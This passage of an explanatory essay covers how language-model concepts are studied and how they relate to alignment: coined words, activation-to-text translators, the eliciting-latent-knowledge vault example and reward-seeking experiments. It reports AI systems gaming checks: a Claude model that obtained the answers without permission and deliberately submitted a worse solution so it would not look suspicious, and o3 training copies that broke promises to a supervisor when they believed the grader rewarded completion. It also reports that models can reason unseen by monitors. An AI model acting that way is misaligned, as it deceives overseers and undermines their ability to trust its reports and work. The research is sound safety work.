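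$$\min_{e_c}\; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x, c).$$

The final version also penalises the model's default responses. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the new word can work only through distinctions the model already makes. This is also why it makes sense to ask the model about the word.

Each word had 2,100 training examples, made from 700 questions. The researchers tested the words on 100 other questions and computed how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

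$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{normal score}}.$$

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 percent of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word and for a longer description of it. Because either could be wrong, they replaced the new word in the prompt with each one and measured the effect. They call this plug-in evaluation, a form of steering that uses ordinary words instead of vectors.

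| Intended quality | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, although Gemma had seen no descriptions of those words in training. Even the best synonym for each quality closed only 39 percent of the gap on average. The descriptions failed most clearly for the frequent use of "like", which made up 9 percent of the words in the training examples. Gemma reproduced this habit fully with the new word, but its descriptions of the habit mostly failed to reproduce it.

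Plug-in evaluation only checks the quality that the researchers measure. The training examples for wrong answers were deliberately incorrect, but one of Gemma's descriptions mentioned truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. Gibberish would also get a high score for wrongness, so a description can pass this test and still describe something different from the examples. The 127 percent in the table therefore doesn't show that the definition is unusually good.

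### When "lack" means brevity

One of the synonyms Gemma gave for the word for one-sentence answers was "lack". Hewitt and colleagues took this for a mistake, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to the length of the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, from 37 sentences to 4.

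They call such a word a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to two models but not to people. The opposite happened with the word for long answers. Gemma's list of synonyms began with "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy", which make sense to people, but "detailed" had no effect on length. Anyone judging the lists just by reading them would have kept "detailed" and rejected the machine-only synonym, even though only the latter worked.

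A blog post on the same work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, adds that directly asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the new word. The training examples were terse in tone as well as short, so the researchers' name for the concept left out the tone. Both models come from Google and may have learned the odd association from similar data, so other companies' models may not have it.

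### Concepts that have no name yet

The same post argues that existing human vocabulary cannot describe everything language models have learned. Models form their concepts from trillions of words, various kinds of reinforcement learning and peculiarities of their design. People coined their words for human purposes, so some machine concepts will have no word that fits, and forcing one onto them will mislead. The post proposes coining new words, as people do among themselves. A new word like "doomscrolling" can then be combined with the rest of the language, and in Hewitt and colleagues' tests, the models handled combinations and negations of new words quite well.

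One objection to new words is that people can already describe a great deal by combining old ones. The table supports this, since descriptions did far better than single synonyms. But the researchers chose those seven qualities themselves and could name each in English, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that people have never thought of. They came closer to such a concept with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability, a quality that no everyday phrase describes. Gemma learned this word together with words for "shorter" and "numerical", while a few examples in the prompt generally failed to produce the same quality.

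A coined word also lets people refer to a concept without teaching them what it covers. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, tested whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned by playing against itself rather than from human games. They extracted directions from its activations, discarded those that were already present in human play or that they could not teach to another network, and found chess positions that illustrated the rest. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. This is modest evidence, because there were only four players and practice alone could be expected to help somewhat. But it suggests that people can learn at least some machine concepts from examples, without a word for them.

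### Translating activations into text

A program that describes any activation in ordinary language would be more convenient, but its descriptions are hard to check because nobody has the correct answer to compare them with. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* judges a description by how well a second model can rebuild the original activation from it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method in detail. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs $z$. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector $\hat h(z)$. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that makes $\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$ small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the best use of the text. The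 researchers report the share of variation that survives the round trip,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. They first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, which gave a value of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

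This reward doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code, much as a bird classifier could encode the species in the decimals of a "has wings" score. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

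The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements, and training did not reduce their rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text doesn't mention. The reward may explain this, since the verbalizer is rewarded for naming the wrong chronicle if doing so helps the reconstructor get close to "Korean history". Consistent with this, deleting false but related statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, and deleting true statements worsened it most. Statements were more often true when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

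Researchers can test a description of a model's activations by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to match about half the time. This could happen simply because the added vector makes "mouse" more likely.

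Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, and it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained neither the answer nor any instruction to change it, so the descriptions had evidently captured something that influenced the choice.

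Claims about what a model has registered but not written are the hardest to check. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. No one can directly observe whether those descriptions are right, so the researchers made the tests more realistic and found that such references became rarer. They also took 50 descriptions from each of 50 transcripts of real programming work and marked a transcript if any of its descriptions referred to an evaluation. If each description had a 1 percent chance of doing so by mistake, about 20 transcripts would have been marked. Only two were, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

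Other researchers are trying to make the translations more reliable. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the text that produced an activation. A separate model then answers questions using only this reconstruction, which people can inspect. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that lists the words an activation makes more likely. In preliminary tests, the improved version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

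Demand for such tools is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production already rely on translating activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

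## Are shared concepts enough for shared goals?

Even if we could read every concept in a machine and found that "bakery", "tree" and "promise" meant the same to it as to us, we still wouldn't know what it would try to achieve. A machine needs human concepts to work out what people want, but it could have those concepts and pursue something other than what people want.

### How ignoring someone's view of a situation distorts their goals

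A machine can learn what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees a person's path $\zeta$ through some environment and infers the reward function $R$, a score for outcomes, that would explain it:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R).$$

To calculate $P(\zeta \mid R)$, the observer usually assumes that the person plans well and knows how the environment works. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can go wrong. Someone standing in a bike lane may not have noticed the lane, but an observer who assumes that the person understands the street would conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

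People plan with a simplified version of their situation, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. They represent it by $\tilde T$, the person's idea of where each action leads, as opposed to the true rules $T$. The observer then infers the reward and the construal together:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T).$$

In their main example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

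Suppose we watch three of Alice's trips. On the first, the bakery opens onto the street and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that 95 percent of the time, people take the best option they are aware of, and that the four combinations below are equally likely before we see any trips.

| Alice prefers | She thinks the buildings are | Probability of the three trips |
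|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Unlocked | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | Locked | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Unlocked | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Restaurant | Locked | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings uses only the rows marked "Unlocked" and estimates a 5 percent probability that she prefers the bakery. An observer who uses all four rows estimates about 90 percent.

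Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. A pink and a yellow square stood for the two places to get coffee, and light blue gaps in dark blue blocks stood for the unlocked buildings. When a simulated walker preferred pink but overlooked the gaps, it could reach pink in only one of three mazes. The method that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When the walker understood the gaps, the two methods did about equally well.

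The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. Participants were right 98 or 99 percent of the time in three of the four scenarios and 70 percent of the time in the hard one. Across the scenarios, their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the other method's. Rane and colleagues conclude that people reason about one another's concepts when they infer goals. But a correlation over four scenarios is imprecise, and the instructions had told participants that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to the gaps. The joint method had similar help, because the researchers had programmed in the one feature that a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that real settings have countless such features.

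### How large the loss can be

Rane and colleagues also give a bound, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues. It limits how differently two learners can perform in the real environment if one takes the person's construal into account and the other does not:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\rVert_1 .$$

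$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and the discount $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The last factor, the mismatch, is the sum of the differences between the true probabilities of the outcomes and the ones the person has in mind, for the state $s$ and action $a$ where that sum is largest.

With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the fraction is 0.9/0.01 = 90. If the person gives one outcome of an action 0.01 too much probability and another 0.01 too little, the mismatch is 0.02 and the gap is at most 90 × 0.02 = 1.8. If each error is 0.1 instead, the mismatch is 0.2 and the bound is 18. Total rewards lie between −10 and 10, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a gap of 18 would be close to the largest possible gap of 20.

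An upper bound allows for a loss of this size but doesn't show that one occurs. Someone can be badly wrong about a street they never use and lose nothing by it. The bound is no help in Alice's case, because she is certain that a door won't open when it certainly will. This makes the mismatch 2 and the bound 180, although no gap can exceed 20. The evidence that ignoring a construal leads to wrong conclusions comes from the mazes.

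### The procedure a fake tree can fool

Alice's case shows that a machine needs to know how people see things. But people see some things wrongly, and a machine that copies their concepts may copy the mistakes. A forum post, *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, makes this argument about the concept "tree":

1. People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that takes in what they see and returns "tree" or "not a tree".
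2. A good enough fake can fool this procedure, for instance if the person doesn't know much biology.
3. People don't use "tree" to mean "whatever looks like a tree to me". They would change their answer after learning more, so they are aiming at something that the procedure only approximates.
4. A model that learns to predict what people write benefits from representing the procedure, mistakes included, because the procedure determines what they write. It benefits much less from representing what they are aiming at.

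The model's learned concept of "tree" may therefore include convincing fakes. If someone gave a machine the goal of filling a valley with trees in this sense, fakes would meet the goal.

According to *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, telling the machine that we want actual trees, not things that people take for trees, only "passes the buck". The machine learned the word "actual" from human sentences too, and people call a tree actual when it has passed whatever tests they know. A longer definition leads to more words of the same kind, as in Harnad's dictionary. People may not even be aiming at a single thing, since their views could keep changing as they learned more, or settle on something that still isn't right.

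The fourth premise is too simple, because people also write about finding out that they were wrong. To predict a story in which a tree falls over and turns out to be papier-mâché, a model must track both what the characters believe and what is true. A capable model probably represents both, so the bigger difficulty is that training, or an instruction, may pick out the wrong concept, rather than that the model lacks the intended one.

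### A translator and a simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this difficulty in a setting where the model must represent the relevant fact. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what a camera would show if the AI took a given series of actions. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. But some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering.

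The researchers want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. The reporter could do this in two ways. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe and answers with that.

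| What happened | What people conclude from the video | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in plain view | In the room | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Gone | No | No |
| It is there, but a reflection hides it | Gone | Yes | No |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera | In the room | No | Yes |

People supply the training labels, so the label always agrees with the second column. In the first two rows, both reporters match it. In the third, people are mistaken, so the translator's correct answer is marked wrong. If people make such mistakes on 10 of 1,000 videos, the simulator scores 100 percent and the translator 99. In the last row, the label again favours the simulator. The trainers could leave out every case they are unsure about, but then both reporters would get perfect scores, and nothing in the data would favour the honest translator.

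This is the "dax" problem again, but it is harder to solve because the equivalent of the blue triangle is a correctly labeled video that fools people. People can't label such a video correctly just by watching it.

Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows the right label, so a reporter that imitates the observer now does worse than the translator. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would also get these cases right, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

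Another idea received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. It compares two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in only one. The simulator gives the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter's answers could also differ for an irrelevant reason, such as a difference in the vault's temperature.

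These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation, even an unlikely one, in which it fails. They don't claim that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### When translation is cheap

If the data can't distinguish the two reporters, the learner's preference for simple solutions might determine which one it learns. A simulator has to model how people reason about everything that could affect their answer. A translator only has to find the diamond in the predictor's state, which would be easy if the predictor already has a concept close to "diamond", as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. Much of the remaining optimism in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* depends on this possibility.

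Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's complexity depends only on people, whereas the translator's grows the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours. Translation is simple if the predictor tracks objects, but if it tracks atoms, the translator has to recognise a diamond from their positions. With an even stranger predictor, the simulator could be simpler than the translator.

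They have more hope for penalties on computing time, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But penalizing computing time can also cause errors. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Before the thief decides, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that saves time by answering as soon as it can establish either the fact or the belief will report that the diamond is safe, whether or not the thief steals it.

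The distance may also depend on the concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that more capable machines will probably keep human-like concepts of things such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognise them than by the features people use. But physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times, and a machine that surpassed them might do so again. Other concepts exist only for a purpose. Nobody would think of "pawn" without a game to play. A safety property defined in terms of human beings could also fail if the machine later reorganised its picture of the world and lost that concept.

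### Finding a concept without human judges

Recent experiments give some support to the idea that the intended concept can be easy to reach. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels and instead searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where pretrained models are far better than people, the method reached 80 percent accuracy, matching training on correct labels, while five human annotators averaged about 60 percent. The model evidently had the concept already, and the researchers could bring it out without human labels.

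The method failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun. Nothing about the poems would lead a model to that definition, so the method can only find concepts that already stand out to the model.

Truth doesn't always stand out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods, and others that train on easy questions in the hope that the model will also answer hard ones truthfully. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

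They also tested whether the methods could tell if statements from a fact-checking website were correct. Nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, and combining several methods only partly helped. The researchers used fairly small open models and did not test methods that retrain the whole model. But a human simulator uses features like what a character believes, and here that feature interfered with finding the truth even though it did not predict the right answer.

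A reporter can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the predictor's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines two methods in which one language model describes another's activations. On six standard tests, a model that saw only the original text did as well as the better of the two methods, so good scores don't show that the descriptions drew on anything in the activations beyond the text.

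For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people, along with their home countries and favourite foods, and taught these facts only to the model under study. The describing model got every question about them wrong. In another experiment, they taught such facts only to the describing model. It then gave the invented answers 12 to 50 percent of the time, although the activations came from a model that had never learned them. Anyone relying on these descriptions would have been wrong about what the model under study knew.

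No person judges the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders write, so training does not directly reward descriptions that people would believe.

### Modest goals

A concept that includes convincing fakes may be good enough if the machine never searches for them. One commenter on *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* suggests that ordinary human concepts might be enough for an honest machine that accepts correction, helps people build its successor and doesn't optimise too hard. The author replies that this is plausible, but that the post's argument is about far more capable systems. Anthropic reduced blackmail by training on ethical explanations, which fits the comment because the training relied on ordinary concepts of right and wrong.

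The more plans a machine compares, the more likely it is to choose one that only looks successful. Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans produces a fake that people would rate above any real success. A machine that compares ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan. A machine that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it has the highest rating.

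Current models already take into account what people will notice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented for Claude Mythos. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Doing so requires a good understanding of the difference between what happened and what a person would conclude.

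### Feedback from people who can be mistaken

Another commenter expects models to learn how human words correspond to real things once people reward them for acting in the world. A machine that gets approval for cutting down trees would have to learn to find trees. The author replies that a papier-mâché tree can still fool the person giving the approval.

Something like this happened in an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. People were supposed to reward the hand for grasping a ball, but they watched on video and sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for one grasping it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

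Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting feedback to what the person believed had happened. They describe behaviour by features. If $\epsilon_i$ is how strongly the person believes feature $i$ to be present, and $R_i$ is how much they value it, their rating is

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i .$$

Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand near ball", and a person gives a rating of 1 to a video in which the hand is only in front of the ball. A learner that attributes the rating to what actually happened infers that $R_{\text{near}} = 1$. A learner that accounts for the person's belief that both features were present infers only that $R_{\text{grasped}} + R_{\text{near}} = 1$. If a second video, in which the hand is clearly beside the ball, gets a rating of 0, then $R_{\text{near}} = 0$ and so $R_{\text{grasped}}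 = 1$.

Without the second video, the two values would stay ambiguous. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs vary enough across what they observe to cover all combinations of features that can occur. Their result extends the lesson of Alice's coffee from people's actions to their ratings.

The learner still needs to know what people believe about each video and which features they think in. Lang and Forré suggest building this knowledge from a large model's internal features, provided that people's features are a linear function of them. They have not tested this proposal. To act on the result, the machine would also have to recognise a real grasp when people can't, so it would need the kind of translator that Christiano and colleagues are looking for.

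### Describing a better judge

A developer could also try to describe in words what is wrong with the feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much such descriptions can achieve. Each training prompt includes a description of the judge, and after training the prompt describes an ideal judge that the model has never encountered.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It got a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting one. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how suggestible the judge was. When the prompt after training described a judge who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without descriptions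 and 47.6 percent after training with randomly assigned descriptions.

The descriptions clearly had an effect, though three of the nine training runs failed. But the feedback was not always misleading. When $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the model only had to continue a pattern from its training.

The other experiment is harder in this respect, because every training example was politically slanted and the description named the slant. When Harris and colleagues then asked for unbiased writing, the model treated the two sides of an issue even-handedly in 64.8 percent of cases, up from 49.8 percent without the descriptions. The same model had scored 82.0 percent before training on the slanted examples, so the descriptions made up for slightly less than half the drop.

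People know how to add and can usually recognise a slanted article, so these tasks do not show how a model would interpret "a judge who cannot be fooled" when every human judge is fooled. The model could aim for the truth, or for what a more careful person would believe.

### Knowing what a promise is and breaking it

Even a model that has the right concept may not act on it. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward behaves like one that does what the developers intend.

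Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training rather than stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

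| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training, so these numbers don't measure how often released models break promises. But the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. On 14 coding tests, models also sided more with the grader as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

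The late model nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a misunderstanding of the word "promise" can't explain these results. Its written reasoning often made the choice to keep or break the promise explicit. In the terms used for the child and the juice, the model could agree with people on which acts break a promise while the concept played a different part in its decisions than in theirs.

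Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests strengthened this tendency, raising the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. It is less clear what kind of training would weaken it. Developers could add situations in which finishing the task conflicts with keeping a promise, and reward the model for keeping the promise. But that reward also comes from a grader, so a model could earn it by correctly predicting what the grader rewards.
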